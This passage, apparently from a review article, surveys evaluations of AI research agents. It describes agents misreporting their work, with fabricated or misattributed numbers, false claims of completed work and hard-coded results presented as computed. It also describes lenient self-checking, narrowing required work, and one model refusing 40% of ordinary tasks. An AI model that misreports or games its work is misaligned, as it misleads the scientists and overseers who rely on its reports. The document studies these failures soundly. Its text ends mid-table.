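Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A second statistical model used these abilities, along with the task and the harness, to predict which runs would succeed. It produced the finding that reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. The domain and breadth of the task account for another 30.1%.

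These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both harnesses were simple loops without separate planning or memory. More varied harnesses could have accounted for a larger share.

The 1.5% is also an average, and the harness had large effects on one model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 on surface construction in ReAct and 1.00 in the other harness. On the simplest tasks in planning chemical syntheses, it scored 0.05 in ReAct and 0.78 in the other harness. Badly formatted responses appeared in 41% of its trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely made such errors and scored 1.00 on surface construction in both harnesses. A harness can therefore greatly change the score of a model that struggles with its format, even if it matters little on average.

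In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier run. In a workflow domain, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In hypothesis-driven domains, agents improved only when given nearly all of a successful run. When they were given the late steps of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or lower. Agents seldom seem to abandon a wrong line of reasoning once it is part of the run.

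### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can also report a real pattern and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested for this with a simulated detector in ice that records flashes of light from passing particles. The agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on this task 20 times, with four sets of instructions.

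A muon travels in a straight line, and much of its light reaches a nearby detector in a sharp initial burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A good way to tell them apart is the share of light particles (photons) that arrive within a short time *W* of the first one:

early fraction = photons that arrive within *W* of the first ÷ all photons

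With *W* set to one nanosecond and the detector 10 meters away, the early fraction in the open-ended runs was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

None of the five agents that received only the research question chose this measure. Three of them calculated something similar, but their window was the first 20–25% of the time between an event's first and last photons, so its length varied from event to event. At 10 meters, 92% of the photons in electron events fell within this window, compared with 69% in muon events. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst, when in fact muons do.

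The difference came from the number of photons. The median electron event had 114 photons, and the median muon event had 14. With so many photons, an electron event usually includes a few very late ones, which lengthen the total time, so most of the others fall in the first quarter of it. At 25 meters, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappeared. It should have persisted if the agents' explanation were right.

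When Eulig supplied the formula and the physics behind it, all five agents applied it correctly and warned that the measure became unreliable at 25 meters. If the instructions made no difference, a split of five out of five versus zero out of five would occur less than 1% of the time. The result fits the prediction that agents are worse at choosing an analysis than at carrying out one they are given.

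Five other agents received background information with a planted false claim, that electrons have the higher early fraction. All five tested the claim and rejected it. But one then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and defended it by saying that a muon's track geometry spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds. The agent's own data showed a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 meters.

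The last five agents had to follow a checklist that included asking what could be wrong with their conclusions. None defended a wrong explanation. However, three only counted photons, which requires no explanation of arrival times, and the checklist also required every agent to test the detector at 25 meters, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference. Two Gemini models each ran once with the same checklist, and both gave wrong explanations.

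These samples are so small that three cases in five could reflect a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. Eulig was also the only person to classify the runs. The study shows that the failure happens in more than one family of models, but not how often.

Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation under conditions the agent did not use to support it. If an agent claims that a measure separates the particles at any distance, a researcher can use the claim to predict the result at a new distance, then run the simulation there. This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations in the study, including three from the Gemini runs. Eulig found the other three only by calculating the correct measure, which nobody would know in advance in a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the cases, so their success rate on new cases is unknown.

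### Noticing a problem without acting on it

In all four studies, some agents recorded evidence of a problem and then disregarded it in their conclusions. In Ríos-García and colleagues' study, one agent proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated the signal that structure should produce. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later dismissed the mismatch as an error in the simulation and submitted the same structure as its final answer.

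| Study | Evidence that the agent noticed | What the agent did next | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | It reported that the data could not decide the question | Gave the original answer anyway | 84% of such runs (Claude) |
| Huang and colleagues | It earned full credit for recognizing a problem in an analysis | Earned only half credit for reflecting the problem in its conclusion | 126 of 425 responses (30%) |
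| Ríos-García and colleagues | Its trajectory contained a contradiction of its hypothesis | Neither revised nor replaced the hypothesis | 8% to 24% of all trajectories, depending on the model |
| Eulig | It tested and rejected a planted false claim | Defended its own measure with physics its data contradicted | 1 of 5 runs |

The 84% and 30% rates are not comparable. The 84% rate comes from a test that forced agents to choose an answer, and it covers only the 35% of runs in which they reported that the data were inconclusive. The 30% rate is the best estimate of how often a recognized problem does not affect an agent's conclusion, because it comes from free-form analyses and a large number of responses. It ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

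Eulig's three open-ended agents do not fit the pattern. Their files contained the data that refuted their explanation, but they never did the calculation that would have revealed the conflict. Agents like these need to run more tests, while an agent that has already found the problem needs a reason, or a way, to act on it.

A simple change to the answer format can be part of the remedy. After Zhang and Li deleted the gene TMPRSS2 from the data, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that it was missing, called its own answer a "low-confidence extrapolation" and still gave the expected answer. When they added the option that the data were insufficient, the model chose it. Across all the questions, the Claude agents chose this option in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on intact data. Their score against the original key fell from 77% to 31% when the evidence was withdrawn, while their accuracy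 on intact data did not drop.

The extra option helped much less with reversed evidence, where the share of marks for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%. "Insufficient data" would have been wrong there because the data did support an answer, but to reach it the agent had to give up what it believed.

Agents' statements about their own uncertainty can still be a useful warning to scientists who read more than the final answer. On reversed data, agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs that followed the evidence, but in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer.

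### Whether the traps are too artificial

Critics could object that an agent is right to distrust doctored data. When Zhang and Li moved the activity of the gene RHO in the data from rods to cones, both light-sensing cells in the eye, Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. In a real dataset, a mislabeled column would be more likely than a discovery that overturns decades of research on the retina.

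That defense covers only some of the failures. A careful scientist who overruled the data would say so and explain why, but in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology. Agents also followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs, slightly above the overall rate of 61%.

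Some of the evidence involves no doctored data. In six of Huang and colleagues' hypothesis tasks, the surprising result comes from real measurements. For example, the gene DUSP4 carries a chemical mark that usually indicates an active gene, but it is almost inactive in these data. The runs that Ríos-García and colleagues coded contained no planted contradictions, and Eulig's open-ended agents made errors without any trap.

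The objection is stronger against using these figures as general error rates, because most of Huang and colleagues' tasks contain a planted problem, and real datasets may have fewer problems or different ones. Suppose an agent mishandles 30% of the problems it notices. If it notices a problem in one analysis in ten, that failure affects about 3% of analyses. If it notices one in half of them, the figure is 15%. The experiments measure how often agents mishandle the problems they notice, but calculating the overall rate also requires knowing how often they notice problems in real analyses.

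### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

Two of the studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Eulig tested Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The rates from these two studies should not be read as estimates for current agents.

The other two studies tested models from 2026 and found that they had improved but still did not always follow the evidence. In Huang and colleagues' analysis tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 31 out of 100 for recognizing problems and 30 for drawing conclusions that reflected them, while Claude Opus 5 scored 86 and 79. Opus 5's conclusions still did not fully reflect about a fifth of the problems it had recognized.

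Models that know more may be worse at following evidence that contradicts what they know. In Zhang and Li's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 answered the most questions correctly without data and followed reversed evidence least often, while Haiku 4.5 answered the fewest correctly and followed it most often. With so few models and questions, this pattern could be chance. The test with coded gene names is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. Sonnet 5 followed the reversed evidence in 43% of runs when it could recognize the genes and in 97% when it could not.

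Huang and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5, but it refused 40% of the data and analysis tasks and completed only 2 of the 22 hypothesis tasks. Its results are too incomplete to show whether it would have done better than the others.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

Ríos-García and colleagues coded what agents wrote as they worked, and Eulig coded what they wrote in their final reports. Earlier experiments cited by Zhang and Li have shown that models do not always write down what determined their answer. An agent might use a result without mentioning it, and the coding would count it as ignored. An agent might also write a careful analysis to justify an answer it had already chosen from memory.

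Zhang and Li prove that no evaluator can tell from a single run whether an agent follows the evidence. Two agents could produce identical trajectories and answers on the original data even though only one of them would change its answer if the data changed. An evaluator who sees only the original run must give both the same grade. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a second run with different evidence.

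Zhang and Li compared final answers, so the results on reversed evidence do not depend on trusting the agents' own statements. The evidence that agents noticed a problem is less secure because it comes from those statements. An agent that wrote that a gene was missing had clearly noticed this at some point, but it may not have taken it into account when choosing its answer.

Whether an agent's explanation played any part in how it reached its result matters less for Eulig's agents. A scientist who reads that electrons produce the sharper burst of light has received a false explanation either way.

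## Complete AI-written papers checked against their records

An agent that writes a complete paper also leaves behind code, logs and result files, so evaluators can compare what the paper reports with what the agent did. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) made this comparison for an early version of The AI Scientist. Coding errors stopped five of its 12 experiments from running, and four of the seven papers it wrote about the rest contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. Later that year, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) described a newer system that was given a published paper and its code to build on. An automated reviewer rated the resulting papers well above those of earlier systems, but the developers still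 reported fabricated descriptions, which they found hard to detect.

### Fifteen follow-ups chosen by scientists

Into the Unknown (October 2026) applies the same comparison to much stronger agents. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied the 15 follow-up directions, in fields from plasma physics to color perception. One direction is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to replace part of a model of the forces between atoms with a learned component, then measure how much training data this saves.

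Nine agents each wrote a paper on every direction, 135 in total. For each direction, an agent started with the original paper, its code and data, and a task description listing every condition the new paper had to meet. It could use the internet and had no time limit, and for six of the directions it had eight high-end graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it check whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds.

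GPT-6 Astra, acting as the judge model, then graded each paper in three separate checks:

- Integrity: whether the paper matches the code and logs, without fabricated or unverifiable claims
- Completeness: whether the agent supplied all the required files and records
- Sufficiency: whether the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up

The scientists first described their standards in their own words. Claude Opus 5 turned these descriptions into detailed conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to its drafts. For example, one draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the scientists changed this to at least four.

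None of the 135 papers passed all three checks. All of them failed the sufficiency check, 134 failed completeness and 114 failed integrity. The only paper that passed the completeness check came from GPT-6 Astra, and it also passed integrity.

| Agent's model | Integrity conditions met | Papers that met all of them (of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% (of 15) | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
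| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

Three agents wrote all 21 papers that passed the integrity check. Opus 5.5 met slightly more of the conditions than Sol, but its failures were spread over more papers, so fewer of its papers passed.

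The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. Outright cheating was rare; two papers presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them. More typically, an agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs when the logs showed 320, or reported ten repetitions when it had run nine.

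Most of the completeness failures were due to missing paperwork. In 128 papers, required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation, were inadequate. On sufficiency, the judge found that 120 papers departed from the required method or protocol and 83 missed the scientist's targets. The remaining 52 papers failed for reasons other than a missed target.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

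Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers back to the agents' files to see whether unsupported numbers were more often invented or real results attributed to the wrong experiment. The files supported 158 of the 211 reported results. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had selected the numbers, the researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

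One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's result. A third paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computational overhead, but the only match in the files was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The remaining six numbers appeared nowhere in the files, but they weren't necessarily fabricated. An agent could have calculated a number while writing without saving it, or taken it from earlier literature.

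The sample overrepresented easily traced results, so 53 out of 211 is not the papers' error rate. The adjusted figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked support.

Searching an agent's files for a number is a poor way to catch such mistakes, because a misattributed number is there to find. This simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on each matching result:

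score = words in common ÷ √(different words in both together × words around the number)

Suppose a sentence has four relevant words, a label has three, and they have two in common. Together they contain five different words, so the score is 2 ÷ √(5 × 4), or 0.45. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. It also repeats the search for up to ten nearby values that the agent did not report, and rejects the match if any of them scores as high. For a reported 0.4583, these decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

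In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 in a results file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, no decoy scored as high, and the program certified the number. In another paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

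Human annotators judged 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers the program certified to be traceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognized far more of the traceable numbers than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 results the program declined to certify were traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a result more closely rather than evidence of an error.

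### How 98% of conditions can yield no valid papers

GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions but produced no valid paper. The arithmetic that explains Opus 5.5's few passes also applies to Astra's integrity results. With 17.6 integrity conditions per paper and independent failures, a 97.8% pass rate per condition would mean that about 67% of papers, or ten out of 15, met every integrity condition. In fact, 11 of Astra's papers did.

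The other two checks add about 61 conditions per paper, and Astra met 83.6% of these. If failures were independent, the chance of a paper meeting all 61 would be less than one in 50,000. To pass both checks half the time, an agent would need to meet about 98.9% of the conditions. An agent that narrowly misses and one that fails badly could therefore both score zero valid papers.

Into the Unknown also has a more lenient grade, which requires a paper to meet 90% of the conditions in a check. By that standard, 13 of Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity check, eight passed completeness and four passed sufficiency, so at most four could have passed all three.

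There are good reasons to grade strictly: the scientists described these conditions as necessary, the agents knew them in advance, and a single false result can invalidate a paper's conclusion. But strict grading gives the same failing grade to a paper with a missing log and a paper that reports an experiment that never happened.

Some human-written papers would also fail strict grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study of roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That test was much narrower than the one in Into the Unknown, so the rates are not comparable. Nobody had pursued the 15 directions before, so there are no human-written follow-ups to grade under the same rules. The 84% failure rate on integrity means that readers cannot rely on these papers as written, but it does not measure how much worse they are than a scientist's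 first draft.

### GPT-6 Astra as a judge of its own work

GPT-6 Astra, acting as a judge, gave itself the highest grades. OpenAI's models also wrote 17 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check, which would be a concern if the judge favored its own work or its developer's.

To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same rubrics. OpenAI's agents still did best, failing 1.3% of integrity conditions, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's and 23.9% for the open-weight models. Favoritism by the original judge is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking. Claude was more lenient than the original judge toward every group, and most of all toward Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between groups was small enough to be chance.

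The number of passes depended much more on the judge. Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six. Claude failed one of those six and passed seven of the 24 that Astra failed. If those rates held for all 135 papers, about 50 would pass with Claude as the judge instead of 21, and most would still fail. That estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small.

Even the finding that no paper was valid may depend on the judge. In a separate test for Into the Unknown, Astra and Claude each graded the same 52 papers four times. Astra's four verdicts on integrity agreed for 86.5% of papers and Claude's for 69.2%. Claude's four runs disagreed about whether one paper passed all three checks, so at least one run must have judged it valid.

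Experts who had written the original papers read follow-ups by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written each one. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a follow-up met its goal. It agreed less often about scientific quality and impact, where the rubrics covered 75% of the experts' 73 criticisms and the judge agreed with 64% of those it could assess. One expert complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a rubric condition.

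This comparison started from the experts' criticisms, so it tests whether the judge notices faults that experts notice. It is much weaker evidence on whether the judge also fails papers for faults that experts would excuse. None of the questions asked the experts to check a paper against its logs, which is the check that reveals integrity failures.

The number-tracing program doesn't depend on a judge model. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to better traceability, because the program recognized about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But they deliberately drew about 40% of their sample from numbers the program had certified, which pushes the recognized share toward the same value for every agent. Some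 of the gap could therefore come from OpenAI's agents labeling their files in a way the program can match.

The program and the judge disagreed most about Claude Opus 5.5. For the Opus 5.5 papers that the program could check, the judge's average integrity score was 93%, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers. The rubrics average only 2.4 conditions per paper about tracing numbers, so a paper can pass integrity even if some of its numbers are wrong. The judge may have checked the headline results and missed errors elsewhere.

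### Reviewers who see only the paper

Most scientific reviewers never compare a paper with its logs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, using a benchmark called ResearchArena. They gave three coding agents only a broad area of computer science, such as computer vision or operating systems, and the agents chose their own research questions. Each agent made three attempts in each of the 13 areas, for a total of 117 papers.

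An automated reviewer that read only the text gave papers by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 on a ten-point scale. Human papers averaged 5.59 if a leading machine learning conference had accepted them and 5.34 if it had rejected them. Human reviewers separated the accepted and rejected papers much more clearly, by 1.52 points rather than 0.25. An agent can therefore match the average human score on this test without writing papers that a conference would accept.

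Scores fell when Zhang and colleagues used reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs. Claude Code's average fell by 0.85, and the average for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, fell by 0.42. Two of the researchers then examined every paper alongside its files.

| Agent | Papers whose results did not match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
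| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

The first column adds up to about 44 of the 117 papers, or 38%. This average is a poor estimate for any one of the three agents, even though all of them worked in the same simple harness on the same subjects.

Codex's low error rate partly reflects the kind of research it chose. Most of its papers were controlled empirical studies, often described as pilots, and many were too small to establish much. Kimi Code mostly proposed new methods and often failed to carry out its own plan. An agent can earn a high integrity score by promising little and reporting it accurately, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of scientific value.

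Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the papers met the standard of a top conference. Their comparison with human work is incomplete because they did not include files when reviewing human papers, which might also have lost points under that review. All three models are now several generations old.

### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested what agents do when they can review and correct one another. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a site for sharing and discussing preprints, led the study. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. Human operators provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the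 files they came from.

Other agents recomputed the main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were not simply reporting success. According to Maier, about a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own work before publishing it.

Interpretation was much worse. Among 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. The same mistake appears in the human study of a rare breast cancer that Liu and colleagues examined. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from a service that had limited their requests and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

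Text-only review worked poorly at a journal the agents founded. Its referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees could not tell a disclosed limitation from a hidden defect. When the journal's editor instead read the code behind three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One of the programs replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

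A guest editor also converted 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' opinions were thus a rough guide to severity, and testing on the data was needed to establish whether a criticism overturned the conclusion.

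Ahmad and colleagues also had two Gemini models score 202 agent papers and 202 human preprints in a blinded comparison. The agent papers scored about two points higher out of ten on rigor and on how well their claims matched the evidence, but slightly lower on novelty. These scores deserve little weight because the judges read only the text, and all 21 hosted text-only judge configurations in the study failed a basic check with scrambled words. The agents' advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results.

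A more informative comparison looked at what papers contributed to continual learning, which is teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Among the human papers, 76% presented a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agent studies had not been through any such selection. Even so, most of the agents diagnosed problems in test systems they had built themselves and proposed no remedy.

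### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The same autumn, an AI system produced hundreds of new mathematical results with few known errors. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company organized the results into 372 groups, each covering a problem the model had solved or made progress on. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6 and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

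The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts. This is only a lower limit on the error rate, because experts could not have read 722 papers in one day.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a program can verify every step. For an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people worked with a model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof of every result.

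### Novelty or the lack of a checker

The mathematics problems were as new as the follow-ups in Into the Unknown, so novelty alone cannot explain why one set of papers has so many more known errors. The two sets differ less when every attempt is counted. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 91% of its problems, and those attempts do not appear among the 372 groups of results. In Into the Unknown, agents submitted a paper on every direction, including those where their methods had missed the target. Most attempts at new problems fail in both fields, but a developer with a reliable checker can discard the failures before anyone reads them.

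Many of the failures in Into the Unknown also had little to do with novelty. For example, an agent's logs record whether it ran nine repetitions or ten, and a script could have compared the logs with the paper. The agents knew that graders would make this comparison, but the audit of their trajectories found that they often checked their own work too leniently. In the 936-agent study, where a ledger tied numbers to files, the audits found no false headline numbers. The ledger may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies also differed in their agents, tasks and audits.

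Agents also do well on open-ended problems when a program can score the answer. *Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned research papers into environments where an agent tries to improve on each paper's method. Leading agents beat the human authors' method 74% of the time. This is strong evidence that agents can find better methods when they have a clear measure of progress, but weaker evidence that they can do original research, because the human authors had already found the question and a working method, and the models may have read later papers that improved on it.

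A checking program cannot fix every kind of error. It can confirm that a result was not statistically significant, but the agents that took such results as proof of no effect had misinterpreted correct numbers. It also could not have supplied the new methods that were missing from most of the continual learning studies.

The mathematics release is also an imperfect test of a checker's effect. More than half of its manuscripts had no machine-checkable proof, so the low number of withdrawals must have other causes too, such as a stronger model, careful selection or errors that nobody has found. A better experiment would give the same agents the same 15 directions, with and without a program that compares every reported number with the logs before submission. If the lack of a checker explains most integrity failures, the program should make them much rarer, even if the papers still miss the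 scientists' targets.

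## How long runs go off course

Evaluators can check a finished paper against its files to tell whether the agent reported its work accurately. But an accurate paper can still fail because of a choice the agent made days before it started writing, and evaluators have to follow the run itself to find that choice.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, followed two runs from start to finish. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote it to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the paper's answer on the web, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

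The Personas question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The TabPFN question was how to build an alarm for a family of models that make predictions from tables. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from, and the alarm should go off only when accuracy drops.

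Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for graphics processors, and full web access. The deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth because both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviews rated as weak rejects.

In their reviews, David Africa gave the Personas paper a 2 out of 6 and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper a 1. Before the runs, 12 collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

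The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. The low scores therefore came from what the agents chose to do. These two papers differ in this from the follow-ups in Into the Unknown, where false claims were common.

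### The Personas run from plan to paper

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It stopped after five hours, once the first method had produced some basic positive results, and disregarded the other two methods. Agents in Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs had also committed too soon, so the researchers barred the agent from writing the paper for the first 48 hours. However, a subagent could lift the ban by rating the exploration as sufficient.

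Within ten hours, the agent had also given up its most ambitious goal, which was to show that a trained trait carries over to behavior the training did not cover. An early test found no such effect. The agent then devoted its computing power to the negative result, repeating it on several sizes of one model and on a second model family.

A subagent that could see only the PDF scored the first draft 3 out of 10. The agent ran the stronger experiments this reviewer asked for. One gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent revised the paper around the weaker result and reported that it had finished, although its own review still rated the paper below a weak accept. It had most of its model credit left and could have gone back to the two methods it had skipped. It used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.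 It recorded the failure and stopped, having spent just over a third of its credit.

The automated reviews had identified most of the faults that Africa later raised. The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). In its final self-review, it described them as hand-picked and questioned how it had measured them, and Africa later made both criticisms. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so the measure could rise even if little else about the model had changed.

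The agent responded to such criticism mostly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues think it failed to prioritize, because the automated reviews listed fatal objections alongside minor ones and the agent gave them similar weight. The caveats made the papers more honest. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's thorough account of its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible score, since admitting that an experiment is weak does not strengthen it. The caveats also made the writing worse, and Africa found the Personas paper "dense and heavily hedged".

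### Dead ends, dropped ideas and unimportant findings

People use "going off course" for three failures that need different remedies. An agent can keep working on an approach after the evidence shows it will not answer the question. It can drop a good idea because one weak test failed. Or it can spend its time on a real result that no scientist in the field would care about.

The TabPFN run shows how hard it can be to tell the first two apart. The agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the model's internal signals could not improve an alarm, and spent much of the remaining time revising a paper about this negative result. The paper received a weak reject in each of ten rounds of automated review.

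The agent may have been right to reject each signal it tried. Its tests were small and relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data, but Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, wrote that those signals do fail. The agent's mistake was to infer from a few failures that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Because it had decided that the problem had no solution, it had no reason to look for a seventh approach.

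How much a failed test should count against an idea depends on the test's power. If the prior is the chance that the idea was good before the test, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(idea is good, given a failed test) = prior × (1 − power) ÷ (prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − α))

If an idea has an even chance of being good, failing a test with an α of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 lowers that chance from 50% to 17%. If the power is only 0.3, the chance falls only to 42%, so the agent has learned very little. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test with a power of 0.3 would lose 70% of its good ideas. If it started with three good ideas, it would lose all of them about a third of the time.

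The order in which agents test hypotheses makes this worse. Kirgis and colleagues observed that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and moved on to safer ones, so a series of weak tests left them with their least interesting idea.

In Edison Scientific's announcement of Kosmos, Rodriques and Hinks write that it "often goes down rabbit holes" or chases "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". They present these as alternatives, and later write that in a rabbit hole, Kosmos pursues "spurious statistical correlations or other unpromising avenues of inquiry". Repeating the analysis on new data could expose a spurious correlation, but an irrelevant finding can be true, so only someone who knows the field can recognize it. They give no measure of frequency beyond "often".

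In the Kosmos paper, Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their audit did not assess whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to yield insight. They add that Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret. A run could therefore score well on every statement in the audit and still have spent most of its 12 hours on uninteresting questions.

The remedies can conflict. A rule that makes an agent persist with failing ideas will save some good ones but also make it spend longer on bad ones. Stronger tests help with both problems, because the agent rejects bad ideas sooner and good ideas less often. Neither remedy helps an agent that is testing something unimportant.

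### Sixty-four audited trajectories

Two runs are too few to show how common these failures are. Lee and colleagues read a random sample of 64 trajectories from Into the Unknown to look for recurring behavior. A single trajectory could show several kinds of behavior.

| Behavior | What the agent did | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient self-checking | Treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence | 58 of 64 (91%) |
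| Insufficient backtracking | Recognized that it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or settled for a worse solution | 34 of 64 (53%) |
| Reduced scope | Replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal | 21 of 64 (33%) |

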